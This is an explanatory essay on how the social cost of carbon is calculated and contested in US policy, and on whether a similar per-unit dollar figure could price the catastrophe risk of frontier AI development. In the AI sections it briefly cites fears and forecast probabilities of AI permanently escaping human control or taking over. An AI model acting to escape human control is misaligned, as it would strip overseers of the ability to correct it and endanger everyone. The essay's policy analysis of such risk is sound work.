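# Social cost of carbon methods as a template for a social cost of frontier AI risk

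## What the social cost of carbon measures, and what an AI version would measure

The social cost of carbon (SCC) is an estimate, in dollars, of the harm that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does over all the years it warms the planet. Economists have published such estimates since at least the early 1990s, and governments use them mainly in cost-benefit analysis. For example, a rule requiring more efficient cars costs money now, and the SCC lets an analyst put a dollar value on the emissions it prevents. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began using an SCC in 2008. Germany has its own version, and US states such as New York and Minnesota use the SCC in decisions about electricity.

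Frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models and the work of building their successors, may also endanger people who have no part in it. Some researchers fear that a powerful enough system could permanently escape human control or help someone kill a large share of humanity. A social cost of frontier AI risk would be the dollar value of the catastrophe risk that one more unit of this work adds. "Catastrophe" here means any outcome that kills most or all people or permanently ends human control, though studies differ in which of these they model.

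### External costs and corrective taxes

An external cost is harm to people other than those who cause it, which market prices leave out. The economist Arthur Pigou set out the idea in 1920, using factory smoke as an example. If a factory's soot costs its neighbours $30 in laundry and repainting for every tonne of coal it burns, and the owner doesn't have to pay for that damage, he will burn another tonne even for $1 of profit. The town as a whole ends up $29 worse off.

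A corrective, or Pigouvian, tax makes him pay the missing $30. He then burns a tonne of coal only when it earns him more than $30, and a filter that costs $20 a tonne, which he had no reason to buy before, is now worth buying. Some smoke remains, from the coal that is worth more than the damage it does. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives the usual rule that the tax rate should approximate the marginal external cost, which is the harm from one more unit of the activity. A lower tax leaves part of the harm unpriced, and a higher one stops worthwhile production.

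This depends on knowing the $30. A factory's neighbours can add up their laundry bills, but a tonne of carbon dioxide will cause damage in every country and over centuries, and many of the people it will harm are not yet born. The SCC is an attempt to add up the cost of that damage in advance.

### How economists calculate the SCC

Carbon dioxide is a stock pollutant, meaning that it accumulates and its harm depends on the total amount. Unlike soot, which clears from the air in days, a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted this year will add to warming long afterward. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) therefore counts damage through 2300. Some damage occurs after that, and the agency notes that a longer horizon would raise the estimate.

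Analysts estimate the social cost of carbon with an integrated assessment model (IAM), a computer model that links the economy, emissions, climate and damages. They first project population, income and emissions for every year of the run. *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (Sarinsky and Weatherford, 2024) explains that population and income affect not only emissions but also how much a given amount of warming costs. A climate model then turns the emissions into temperatures and sea levels. A formula called the damage function converts physical changes such as warming into losses of income or welfare, for instance from heat deaths, flooded property or lower crop yields. The EPA counts gains as well as losses, so the result is a net figure.

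One run of this chain gives total climate damage, which is not yet the SCC. To get the harm from a single tonne, the analyst runs the entire model a second time with a pulse, a small extra emission in one chosen year, and leaves every other input alone. Subtracting the first run's damages from the second's gives the extra damage in each later year. The last steps are to scale those yearly amounts down to present value with a discount rate, add them up, and divide by the size of the pulse:

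SCC in year *t* = (1 / *q*) × the sum, over every year *s* from *t* to the end of the run, of [*D*(*s*, with pulse) − *D*(*s*, without pulse)] / (1 + *r*)^(*s* − *t*)

Here *q* is the pulse in tonnes, *D* is the world's climate damage in a given year, and *r* is the yearly discount rate. This version uses a constant rate, but the EPA lets it vary over time.

An invented example with only three years of damage shows the arithmetic. The pulse is one million tonnes, emitted in year 0, and the discount rate is 2 percent.

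| Year | Damage without pulse ($ million) | Damage with pulse ($ million) | Extra damage per tonne | Present value per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400,000 | 400,020 | $20 | $19.61 |
| 2 | 410,000 | 410,030 | $30 | $28.84 |
| 3 | 420,000 | 420,025 | $25 | $23.56 |
| Total | | | $75 | about $72 |

The SCC in this toy world is $72 a tonne. A 5 percent discount rate would lower it only to $68, because three years is a short time. The rate matters far more in a real model run, which covers centuries. In the EPA's results for 2020 emissions, lowering the starting rate from 2.5 to 1.5 percent nearly triples the SCC.

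Because of the subtraction, nobody has to trace a particular flood to a particular tonne. The baseline still matters, since a tonne emitted into a hotter, richer world usually does more damage in dollar terms. The models also contain many uncertain numbers, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The EPA draws values for these from probability distributions and repeats the calculation many times. The results have a long right tail, meaning that a few outcomes are much worse than the typical one.

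Two features of the SCC matter for any attempt to copy it. First, it measures harm, and the EPA warns against confusing it with the price a government would need to hold warming below a chosen limit. Second, any kind of damage that a model omits is counted as zero, so the EPA says its own figures are probably too low. The effects its modelling mostly leaves out include abrupt ones, where the climate or a society passes a threshold and does not come back. An AI version would consist almost entirely of effects of this kind.

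### Pricing a catastrophe that may never happen

Climate damage happens every year in varying amounts, while an AI catastrophe either happens or does not. The AI calculation therefore has to use changes in the probability of a catastrophe, and economists borrow the tools for this from the study of other rare disasters.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability that the catastrophe has happened by the end of that period is 1 − e^(−*H*). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year and means a probability of about 11 percent. The probability is below 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once.

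The other tool is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. That is roughly the figure the US government uses in health and safety rules, according to an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). In the article, the economist Charles Jones points out that at this value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than US yearly output per person.

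With these in hand, the AI counterpart of the SCC is a product of two factors:

Social cost of frontier AI risk = (added probability of catastrophe per unit of development) × (loss if the catastrophe happens)

An analyst would estimate the left-hand factor with the pulse method. They would run a model of AI risk once as a baseline and once with an extra unit of development, then take the difference in the probability of catastrophe. The right-hand factor, the present value of the loss, takes the place of the damage function.

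Suppose, purely for illustration, that one large training run raises the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in a million. In a country of 340 million people, that is 340 expected deaths, and at $10 million per death the social cost of the run is $3.4 billion. Counting all 8 billion people alive at the same value gives $80 billion. Raising the probability to one in 100,000 multiplies either figure by ten. The answer depends entirely on inputs that nobody has measured.

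The formula covers only risk. Any benefits of the same training run to bystanders would offset that cost, and some economists think these benefits are large. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that producing more AI chips makes later ones cheaper for everybody, so Pigou's principle might call for a subsidy on compute, the computing power that AI developers buy.

### Where carbon economists have been before

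A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, which makes it a convenient unit. Even so, the EPA needs separate values for methane and nitrous oxide, because the gases act over different lengths of time, and a separate value for each year of emission. AI development has no obvious equivalent unit. Faivre and Cen's examples of things a government could tax include compute, electricity and tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. All of these are measurable, but risk may not rise in proportion to any of them. Lester argues in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that a thousand motorists do a thousand times the harm of one, whereas the first company to train a model with a new capability adds more risk than the companies that later train its equal. If that is right, the social cost of a given amount of compute depends on who uses it and when.

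**Likelihood.** Climate modellers can check a good part of their chain against the temperature record, but the published probabilities for AI are judgments, and they vary widely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent, as well as estimates from two forecasting groups: 25 percent for AI takeover by 2100 from Samotsvety, and 75 percent from the AI Futures Project. The 75 percent figure assumes that companies go at full speed from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top human experts, so the estimates differ partly because the groups answered different questions.

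None of those numbers would fit the formula anyway, because it needs the *change* in probability from one more unit. A 25 percent chance by 2100 doesn't show how much the next training run adds. Gan's paper comes closest to estimating that change. It models three labs racing through an 18-month stretch of very rapid progress and calculates how much cumulative hazard they add by finishing a month sooner. The increase is 0.083 for each month saved if the whole stretch carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 0.017 if it carries a 25 percent chance.

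The formula 1 − e^(−*H*) converts those amounts of hazard into roughly 2.2 and 1.3 percentage points of probability. The fivefold gap in hazard becomes less than a twofold gap in probability because, in the more dangerous world, the catastrophe would often happen with or without the extra month. Gan describes the inputs as a scenario, not as estimates of actual risk. One key input is how much protection a month of safety research provides, and in the paper on risk ceilings Gan notes that nobody has measured this in units of hazard.

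**How bad.** The EPA averages three damage functions because researchers disagree about what a degree of warming costs. With AI, the disagreement begins earlier, over which people to count. The loss in the illustration above rose from $3.4 billion to $80 billion when it counted everyone alive instead of only Americans. Adding the people who would otherwise have been born later could raise it enormously, though Shulman and Thornley argue that governments need not go that far, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending against catastrophes than they do now. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* uses the same $10 million per life to estimate the share of national income worth spending each year on the whole problem, but it doesn't estimate the cost of a unit of development. Gan's race model counts only the labs' loss of their own businesses,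 so it offers something like the left-hand factor of the formula without the harm to everyone else.

The discount rate is a problem for carbon because the damage comes long after the emission. It would matter little for a catastrophe within 18 months, since at 3 percent a year a loss that close keeps about 96 percent of its value. Discounting would still affect the estimated size of the loss, through the weight an analyst gives to the later years of life, and perhaps the later generations, that the catastrophe would cut off.

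### The price that developers pay now

No government appears to have published a social cost of frontier AI risk, and no dollar estimate per unit of development seems to be in print, apart from back-of-envelope sums on discussion forums. AI taxes exist as proposals, and in one or two places as law, but they target other things. Faivre and Cen describe a Virginia tax on the electricity that data centres use, a US Senate bill that would take a one-time tax in company stock to start a public wealth fund, and a plan for technology firms to pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. They write that the costs of catastrophic risk "are not priced into their release and scaling decisions".

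A lab has some private reason for care, because a catastrophe would destroy its own business too. In Gan's model of a three-lab race that reason is weak, since each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds and none of the public's losses. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to internal controls and outside audits. It is voluntary, has no penalties, and puts no charge on development, so labs pay nothing for the risk they add.

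## The US interagency figure, from 2010 to its withdrawal in 2025

A dispute over fuel-economy standards for light trucks pushed the US government into pricing carbon. In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set new standards for pickups, minivans and sport utility vehicles of model years 2008 to 2011. It tightened the 2011 standard until the next improvement would cost as much as it was worth. In that calculation, NHTSA put dollar values on congestion, crashes, noise and several air pollutants, but not on carbon dioxide, because it thought the published estimates varied too widely to use.

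Environmental groups and several states sued NHTSA, leading to *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the western states. NHTSA's lawyer argued that the agency had placed no value on carbon, which was different from valuing it at zero. The judges wrote that they failed to see the difference and that the value, whatever it was, was "certainly not zero". The lawyer had conceded that estimates began at $3 per tonne of carbon. A National Academy of Sciences committee, whose work NHTSA relied on elsewhere in the same rule, had used $50 (about $13.60 per tonne of carbon dioxide).

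The omission was large enough to affect the standard. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had calculated that the $50 value could raise the 2011 targets by 0.4 to 1.1 miles per gallon. The whole rule raised the targets by only 1.5 miles per gallon between 2008 and 2011.

The judges agreed with NHTSA that fuel-economy law neither requires nor forbids a standard based on cost-benefit analysis. But they held that an agency that uses cost-benefit analysis, and prices other uncertain benefits, cannot leave out one of the largest. They sent the rule back under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn "arbitrary and capricious" decisions. They told NHTSA to include a figure for carbon but did not choose one themselves.

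Before the 2010 interagency figure, federal agencies had no common value for the social cost of carbon. In one fuel-economy rule, the Department of Transportation used $2 a tonne for damage inside the United States and $33 for damage worldwide. The Department of Energy used a range of $0 to $20, and the EPA had suggested preliminary values of $40 and $68.

### Three models with the same inputs

In 2009 the Obama administration set up the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon to agree on one set of estimates. Two White House offices convened it: the Council of Economic Advisers and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations. Its members came from the EPA and the departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Energy, Transportation and the Treasury. The group used published estimates as a stopgap and then ran its own calculations. Its *Technical Support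 Document* (2010) describes those calculations.

The interagency figure was based on three integrated assessment models already well known to climate economists. William Nordhaus first presented DICE in 1990. It links global average temperature to losses for the world economy. Those losses cut investment, so damage in one year also lowers income in later years, which raises the social cost of carbon in DICE by about 25 percent. Chris Hope built PAGE in 1991 for European officials. It divides the world into eight regions and treats most of its parameters as uncertain. Richard Tol developed FUND in the early 1990s, originally to study international capital transfers. It has sixteen regions and adds up separate damages for farming, forestry, water, energy use, health, ecosystems, extreme weather and rising seas.

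Some of the differences between their results had little to do with climate. PAGE normally stopped at the year 2200, for example, while FUND ran to 3000. The working group ran all three to 2300 and fixed three inputs:

- Climate sensitivity, which is the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The group chose a probability distribution with a median of 3 °C and a two-thirds chance of a value between 2 and 4.5 °C. It has a long upper tail, with a 95th percentile of about 7 °C.
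- Population, income and emissions. The group took five scenarios from a Stanford modelling exercise. Four describe roughly business as usual, and in the fifth the world holds greenhouse gases to the equivalent of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide.
- The discount rate, which the group set at a constant 2.5, 3 or 5 percent.

Everything else, including the damage functions, stayed as the models' developers had left it.

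For each combination of model, scenario and discount rate, the group made 10,000 random draws and calculated an SCC from each. With three models and five scenarios, this gave 150,000 estimates per discount rate, which the group averaged with equal weights. It had considered giving the scenarios different probabilities but found too little evidence to do so.

The table shows the average for each model across the five scenarios, for a tonne emitted in 2010 and in 2007 dollars.

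| Model | 5% discount rate | 3% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | $9 | $28 | $42 |
| PAGE | $7 | $30 | $49 |
| FUND | −$1 | $6 | $14 |
| All three pooled | $5 | $21 | $35 |

The pooled figure of $21 is not close to any of the three models' estimates, and without FUND it would have been $29. At a 5 percent discount rate, FUND gives a negative cost, meaning that an extra tonne of CO2 would do slightly more good than harm. Weighting the models equally kept the group from having to choose among them, but it also made the official number depend on which models happened to be in the pool.

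### Damage at 2 and 4 degrees

Most of the disagreement comes from the damage functions. *Current Understanding of Economic Consequences of Climate Change* (Rising, 2024) reproduces Diaz and Moore's 2017 comparison of the three. The table combines their results with the 2010 document's account of how each model handles a climate catastrophe.

| Model | Effect on world income at 2 °C | At 4 °C | Treatment of catastrophe |
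|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | about 1% loss | about 4% loss | Adds the expected cost of one to ordinary damage |
| PAGE | about 1% loss | about 4% loss | A random event, more likely as warming passes a threshold |
| FUND | small gain | about 1% loss | None |

In FUND, warming below about 2.5 °C brings net gains because people spend less on heating and extra carbon dioxide helps crops grow. Damages then rise slowly, mainly because of an assumption that people become less vulnerable to climate-related disease as they get richer. When Diaz and Moore gave all three models the same assumption about income, the spread between them at 4 °C shrank by roughly a factor of three, so differences in that assumption accounted for most of the gap.

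The damage functions have very little evidence behind them at high temperatures. Modellers estimate damage at moderate warming (2.5 °C in DICE), then assume that it grows as some power of temperature. DICE uses a power of 2, while PAGE draws the power at random from between 1 and 3. Suppose the loss at 2.5 °C is 1.5 percent of income (an invented figure). The loss at 6 °C would then be 3.6 percent with a power of 1, 8.6 percent with a power of 2, and 20.7 percent with a power of 3, although all three curves agree at 2.5 °C, the only point with data.

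The choice matters most when the discount rate is low, because a low rate gives more weight to the distant, hotter years. At a 5 percent rate, about 80 percent of the 2010 SCC in DICE comes from years when warming is 3 °C or less. At 2.5 percent, that share falls to about 45 percent.

Catastrophes are even harder to model. In DICE, the chance of a catastrophe at 2.5 °C of warming is 4 percent, while in PAGE it is close to zero. Nordhaus based the DICE component on a survey of experts, and an AI estimate would have to rely on the same kind of evidence.

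### The values that agencies used

The working group gave agencies four numbers, three of which were averages, one for each discount rate. The fourth was the 95th percentile of the 150,000 estimates at the 3 percent rate, the value that only 5 percent of them exceed. In 2010 this fourth figure was $65, about three times the average at the same rate.

The interagency group used the 95th percentile of the estimates at a 3 percent discount rate to represent extreme outcomes. People may be willing to pay more to avoid a small chance of disaster than to avoid a likely but minor loss with the same expected cost, and the average estimates did not account for this. But a percentile can only reflect the outcomes that the models include. FUND does not include catastrophes, and PAGE and DICE use different probabilities for them. At that percentile and discount rate, PAGE gave $113 and DICE gave $58.

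The estimates rose over the next decade. The first two rows below are from the 2010 document, and the third is from the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases' *Technical Support Document* (2021). By then the group had added estimates for methane and nitrous oxide and was using a longer name.

| Estimate | 5% | 3% | 2.5% | 3%, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 document, 2010 emissions (2007 dollars) | $5 | $21 | $35 | $65 |
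| 2010 document, 2020 emissions (2007 dollars) | $7 | $26 | $42 | $81 |
| 2021 document, 2020 emissions (2020 dollars) | $14 | $51 | $76 | $152 |

Inflation explains only part of the rise from $26 to $51, since prices rose by a little over a fifth between 2007 and 2020. Most of the rest came in 2013, when the group switched to newer versions of the same three models. This raised the official figure by more than half, even though the group kept its scenarios, discount rates and climate sensitivity unchanged.

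### Pindyck's objection

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known criticism of this method in a 2013 article, *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* He argued that we can learn very little from the models, because modellers can get almost any SCC by choosing the discount rate and the damage functions have no real basis in theory or data. He thought a carbon price should mainly reflect the likelihood and severity of a climate catastrophe, and that the models can't be used to estimate either. In his view, the apparent precision of a figure drawn from 150,000 simulations is an illusion.

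He still supported a price on carbon and did not conclude that governments should wait. Others used similar doubts to argue against regulation. Kreutzer (2021), in a comment for the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group that opposes most climate regulation, wrote that the models are not robust enough to justify regulating so much of the economy.

Defenders of the SCC mostly accept that the models are crude. The working group called their damage functions incomplete and highly uncertain, but said it could find no better option short of starting its own research programme. Sarinsky and Weatherford give the usual reply that an imperfect estimate is better than none. This is the logic of the 2008 ruling, since an agency that leaves carbon out has in effect given it a value of zero. *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon for Regulatory Impact Analysis*, in the magazine Resources, adds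 that a shared figure makes federal analyses more consistent and easier to check.

The defenders have the better argument on whether to use a number at all, because a regulator has to decide how strict a rule should be, and zero is a worse guess than $21. But this doesn't answer Pindyck's complaint about how much confidence the number deserves, and that complaint applies more strongly to AI. Climate modellers can at least start from crop yields and heat deaths at moderate temperatures, while AI modellers would have no moderate catastrophes to start from, so an official dollar figure with two significant digits could mislead people even more.

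### The National Academies review

The working group asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, to review its method. The Academies produced two reports, in 2016 and 2017. According to Sarinsky and Weatherford, the Academies largely endorsed the group's approach and recommended improvements.

The Academies' main recommendation was a single shared calculation with four separate modules: socioeconomic projections, climate, damages and discounting. Each of the three existing models had its own climate component, damage function and way of connecting them, so a better scientific understanding of warming would not be reflected in the SCC until Nordhaus, Hope and Tol had each updated their models.

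Specialists in each field could then build, test and replace their own part, and each module would pass its uncertainty on to the next. The Academies also wanted regular updates, roughly every five years.

### Withdrawal, restoration and withdrawal again

The second report came out in January 2017, days before Donald Trump took office. In March he signed an executive order that disbanded the working group and withdrew its documents. Agencies then began to count only damage inside the United States, which the group had estimated in 2010 at 7 to 23 percent of the global total. The group had chosen the global figure because emissions from any country do harm everywhere and no country can stop warming alone. Agencies also added a 7 percent discount rate. Together the two changes cut the estimated cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide from about $50 to between $1 and $7.

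In 2020, a federal court rejected the domestic-only values in *California v. Bernhardt*, finding them arbitrary and capricious because they left out most of the harm. The Ninth Circuit had found the same legal fault in 2008 in an analysis that included no value for carbon emissions.

Joe Biden restored the global figure. On his first day, he signed an order that re-established the working group and gave it 30 days to issue interim values, according to Mondaq's *Biden Administration Solicits Comments On Reinvigorating Social Cost Of Greenhouse Gases Metrics* (2021). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Social Cost of Carbon Gets an Interim Update from the Biden Administration* reported the two most quoted values, $51 and $76. The American Economic Association (2021) noted that the interim values were the ones from 2013 and 2016, and that the group had asked for public comments by June 2021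 and promised a fuller update by January 2022 that would respond to the Academies.

That update never appeared. The EPA did the work instead, and in December 2023 it published a figure of about $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020. The EPA used the four-module design that the Academies had proposed almost seven years earlier.

On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump signed the executive order *Unleashing American Energy*, which disbanded the working group again and withdrew its documents, including the 2021 values. The order described the SCC as poor science with no basis in legislation and told the EPA to consider removing it from all federal permitting and regulation. In May 2025, OMB guidance told all agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a statute plainly required one, and in those cases to do no more than the statute required.

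The 2017 changes left agencies with a very small figure. The 2025 guidance left them with none, the same position NHTSA was in in 2006. It is unclear whether a court would again treat having no value as a value of zero. That may depend on whether the agency has put a dollar value on other uncertain benefits in the same rule.

In February 2026 the EPA went on to repeal its 2009 endangerment finding, the formal conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding was the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions, and the EPA repealed those limits too, back to model year 2012. According to the National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency's two main arguments were that the Clean Air Act does not let it regulate vehicles in order to address global climate change, and that ending all greenhouse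 gas emissions from US vehicles would make no material difference to the climate through 2100. States and environmental groups promised to challenge the repeal, and the cases could take years.

*Trump Doubles Down on Climate Denial With Plan to Repeal Power Plant Rules* (Gross, 2026) reported in September that the EPA had also revoked limits on power plants' greenhouse gas emissions, on the grounds that they do not contribute to dangerous air pollution. A cost-benefit analysis that follows the 2025 guidance counts the money power companies save from such a repeal but gives the extra carbon dioxide no dollar value.

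The SCC has lost most of its federal uses in this way, since it affects policy only when an agency is writing a rule that changes emissions. Fuel-economy standards, the subject of the 2008 case, are an exception because NHTSA sets them under a different statute, and the repeal of the endangerment finding left them in place.

### What an official AI figure would need

Agencies began pricing carbon because they were already writing rules that affected emissions. Executive Order 12866 (1993) requires them to weigh the costs and benefits of their regulations, according to the Congressional Research Service. No federal rule appears to limit how much frontier AI a company may develop, so there is no cost-benefit analysis that would use a social cost of frontier AI risk. A licensing rule for large training runs would create the need for such an analysis.

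Even then, a court might not insist on a figure. In the 2008 case, NHTSA relied on a 1992 decision in which the Ninth Circuit had let the EPA ignore recycling as a way to reduce pollution from a waste incinerator. The challengers had offered nothing specific or quantifiable. The 2008 judges thought carbon was different because the plaintiffs had a range of published estimates that did not begin at zero, including an average from 28 peer-reviewed studies. Anyone who sued over AI today would have expert surveys and a few theoretical models but no comparable range of dollar values, which looks more like the incinerator case. A handful of peer-reviewed estimates, even rough ones, could change the legal position.

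A statute would give a social cost of AI risk a firmer basis than an executive order would. The 2025 order criticized the SCC for lacking a statutory basis, and the OMB guidance exempts only calculations that a statute plainly requires. Congress would have to name AI catastrophe as a harm and tell an agency to value it. It would also have to address a version of the EPA's argument about vehicles, because any one AI company can say that its restraint would make no difference while its rivals carry on. That argument is stronger for AI than for carbon. An extra tonne of carbon does extra damage whatever other countries emit, but if a rival would have trained an equivalent model a month later, the first company may have added only a month's worth of risk.

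The figure also lacked a secure institutional home. A president can disband a committee set up by executive order simply by issuing another order, and this happened to the interagency group twice. Moving the work to the EPA, a permanent agency, did not protect it either. A body created and funded by Congress would be harder to abolish, although a hostile administration could still tell agencies to ignore its estimate.

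The carbon group used DICE, PAGE and FUND, which academics had published and civil servants could run themselves. The owner of an AI figure would also need information from the companies that train frontier models, since each company is the first to learn what its model can do and how well its safeguards work. The same company would pay any charge based on that information, so the owner would need a legal right to test models and inspect records.

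Review of an AI risk estimate could follow the carbon example more closely. The EPA put its 2023 figure through public comment and external peer review, and it published the code so that others could repeat the calculation. Separate modules would also suit AI, because few people can judge both how quickly models are improving and the value of a lost life.

A social cost of frontier AI risk would have to be updated much more often than the carbon figure was. In 2010 the working group hoped to revisit its values within two years, but the first full rebuild came thirteen years later. Companies now release new frontier models every few months, so a figure updated on the Academies' five-year cycle would be out of date almost as soon as it appeared. An AI version would probably need a fixed procedure for recalculating the number between full reviews, for example whenever a new model passes a set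 capability test.

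## The EPA's 2023 figure and its damage estimates

To calculate the $190 figure, the EPA replaced the DICE, PAGE and FUND models with the four modules that the National Academies had recommended. It used the figure in a December 2023 rule on pollution from oil and gas operations. Each module has its own body of evidence, so each can be examined separately to see whether anything similar exists for AI.

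### Population, income and emissions

The 2010 group used five fixed scenarios. The 2023 projections came from Resources for the Future, an economic research institute in Washington. They cover thousands of possible futures and give a probability for each range of outcomes.

To project population, two demographers extended the United Nations' forecasting method to 2300. A panel of ten other demographers thought the results left too little room for very low birth rates, so the researchers lowered the bottom of the range for the long-run world average birth rate from 1.66 children per woman to 1.20. In the average projection, world population peaks at 11.2 billion and falls below 10 billion by 2300. Cruder methods can be badly wrong over such long periods. Researchers extended one standard scenario beyond 2100 by three different rules and got about 13, 17 and nearly 30 billion people in 2300.

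For income, a statistical model produced 2,000 growth paths using 118 years of data from 113 countries. Ten economists then gave their own ranges for growth out to 2300, and those who did better on a set of test questions counted for more in the combined forecast. The researchers trimmed the statistical paths based on history and the economists' answers, then gradually increased the weight on the economists' views from zero in 2030 to full weight in 2200. On average, projected income per person grows by about 1.6 percent a year for most of this century and by 1.1 percent a year after 2200.

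Another ten experts also took a test, then projected emissions. The institute asked them to account for possible future climate policies, which four of the five older scenarios had left out. In their average forecast, carbon dioxide emissions peak before 2030 at 42 billion tonnes a year.

### The climate model

The climate module is FaIR, a small model that imitates the large ones run on supercomputers and is fast enough to run thousands of times with different settings. The EPA used 2,237 combinations of settings, all consistent with past temperatures and with the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. In 90 percent of these combinations, a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warms the world by between 2.05 and 5.03 °C. The upper figure is the 95th percentile, which was 7.14 °C in the distribution used in 2010.

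FaIR also corrects the timing of warming. DICE, FUND and PAGE all warmed too slowly after a pulse of carbon dioxide, compared with a set of 256 more detailed models. Slower warming delays the damage, so discounting reduces its present value more.

The EPA was less sure about sea-level rise and used two models, which agree closely until 2100. By 2300, one gives an average rise of 2 metres and the other 4 metres, because the second includes processes that could make the ice sheets melt much faster. The agency kept both because nobody had a good estimate of how likely those processes are.

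### Damage from observed weather

The EPA ran the calculation three times, with a different damage module each time, and averaged the results. The Climate Impact Lab, a group of economists and climate scientists from the University of Chicago, the University of California, Berkeley and other institutions, built the most detailed module, DSCIM. DSCIM divides the world into nearly 25,000 regions and covers deaths from heat and cold, energy use, labor, crops and coastal damage.

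For example, to estimate deaths, the researchers collected death records from 40 countries, which hold 38 percent of the world's people. They first compared hot and cool years in the same place. A place's wealth, hospitals and habits change little from one year to the next, so a jump in deaths during an unusually hot year is probably due to the heat. They then compared different places to estimate how much less harm a 35 °C day does where people are used to the heat or can afford air conditioning.

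The module uses this second comparison to account for warming that no region has yet experienced. If a cool city is expected to be as hot and about as rich in 2080 as a southern city is now, the researchers assume that its people will cope with a hot day about as well as the southerners do now. Coping also costs money, which they estimate by assuming that people spend on protection until another dollar would buy only a dollar's worth of safety. They repeat the calculation with projections from 33 climate models, add up the damage across regions, and fit a curve that relates global damage to global temperature.

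The approach is limited because no city today is as hot as the hottest places on Earth will become. The data are also sparsest where the danger is greatest. The lab could not use death records from India in its main estimate because they did not give ages. When it used them as a check, the model predicted fewer deaths from warming than the Indian data implied, so the module probably understates deaths in hot, poor countries.

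The lab's other damage estimates vary in quality. Its energy data cover 146 countries, but its data on lost work cover only seven. For farming, the lab uses records for six crops that supply two thirds of the world's crop calories, then cuts the estimated losses by 55 percent because farmers can switch crops and countries can trade. Sea level has risen too little for the lab to estimate coastal damage from past experience, so it uses a model that picks the cheapest response (build defences, retreat or do nothing) for each of 9,000 stretches of coast. The model assumes that local officials can foresee the rise perfectly.

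### GIVE and the pooled studies

The second module, GIVE, is part of a model that Resources for the Future and Berkeley developed. It covers 184 countries and four kinds of damage: deaths, farming, energy for heating and cooling, and coasts. Its developers took their estimates from published research instead of analysing raw records.

For deaths, a team of health researchers pooled more than 30 studies to estimate how a rise in temperature changes the death rate in each of nine regions of the world. Most of the studies come from North America, Europe and East Asia. GIVE assumes that people will respond to heat in the future as they do now, so it doesn't account for cool cities adapting as hot ones have. Its farming estimates start from 1,010 published findings about crop yields. A model of world trade turns these into gains and losses at 1, 2 and 3 °C of warming, and beyond 3 °C GIVE extends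 the curve through those points. Its coastal estimates use the same cost model as the Climate Impact Lab's.

The third module is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, by the economists Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner. They found 35 estimates of total climate damage that met their criteria and dropped 15 that repeated others. The curve they fitted to the remaining 20 makes damage proportional to the square of warming, so 4 °C does four times the harm of 2 °C. Their data for high temperatures are estimates that other modellers had to extrapolate.

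Of the several versions of this curve, the EPA chose the one that includes studies of warming above 4 °C, because many of its own simulations go that high before 2300. That version gives lower damage. The agency also left out Howard and Sterner's separate term for catastrophes, which came from five older studies that the agency judged to have no grounding in evidence or in explicit modelling of tipping points. It did not add the 25 percent that Nordhaus and others often include for missing damage. One of the study's authors confirmed that the agency had picked the specification with the lowest result.

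### How much of the cost is deaths

The two sector-based modules break down the cost of one tonne emitted in 2030, using a starting discount rate of 2 percent and 2020 dollars.

| Damage | Climate Impact Lab | GIVE | Howard and Sterner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | $179 | $104 | no breakdown |
| Farming | $4 | $103 | no breakdown |
| Work | $47 | not covered | no breakdown |
| Energy | −$4 | $10 | no breakdown |
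| Coasts | $3 | $2 | no breakdown |
| Total | $233 | $219 | $238 |

(The Climate Impact Lab's rows add up to $229, slightly less than the total the agency gives.)

Deaths from heat, minus the deaths that milder winters prevent, make up about 77 percent of the cost in the Climate Impact Lab's module and 47 percent in GIVE. The EPA values them using a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10.05 million for an American in 2020. For other countries it scales the VSL by income per person, so a death in a country with a tenth of US income counts as about $1 million. The VSL is based on what people will pay to reduce a risk, and poorer people can't pay as much. Some people will find this scaling offensive. It also lowers the estimate, because heat will kill many people in poor countries.

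### The results, and how far the modules agree

The last step is to discount the damage. The agency replaced the old constant rates with ones that depend on economic growth, starting at 2.5, 2 or 1.5 percent. It runs 10,000 random draws for each combination of damage module and starting rate, and the published value is the average. The table gives the results per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020 dollars, with the averages in the last row for each year.

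| Year of emission | Module | 2.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Climate Impact Lab | $110 | $190 | $330 |
| 2020 | GIVE | $120 | $190 | $310 |
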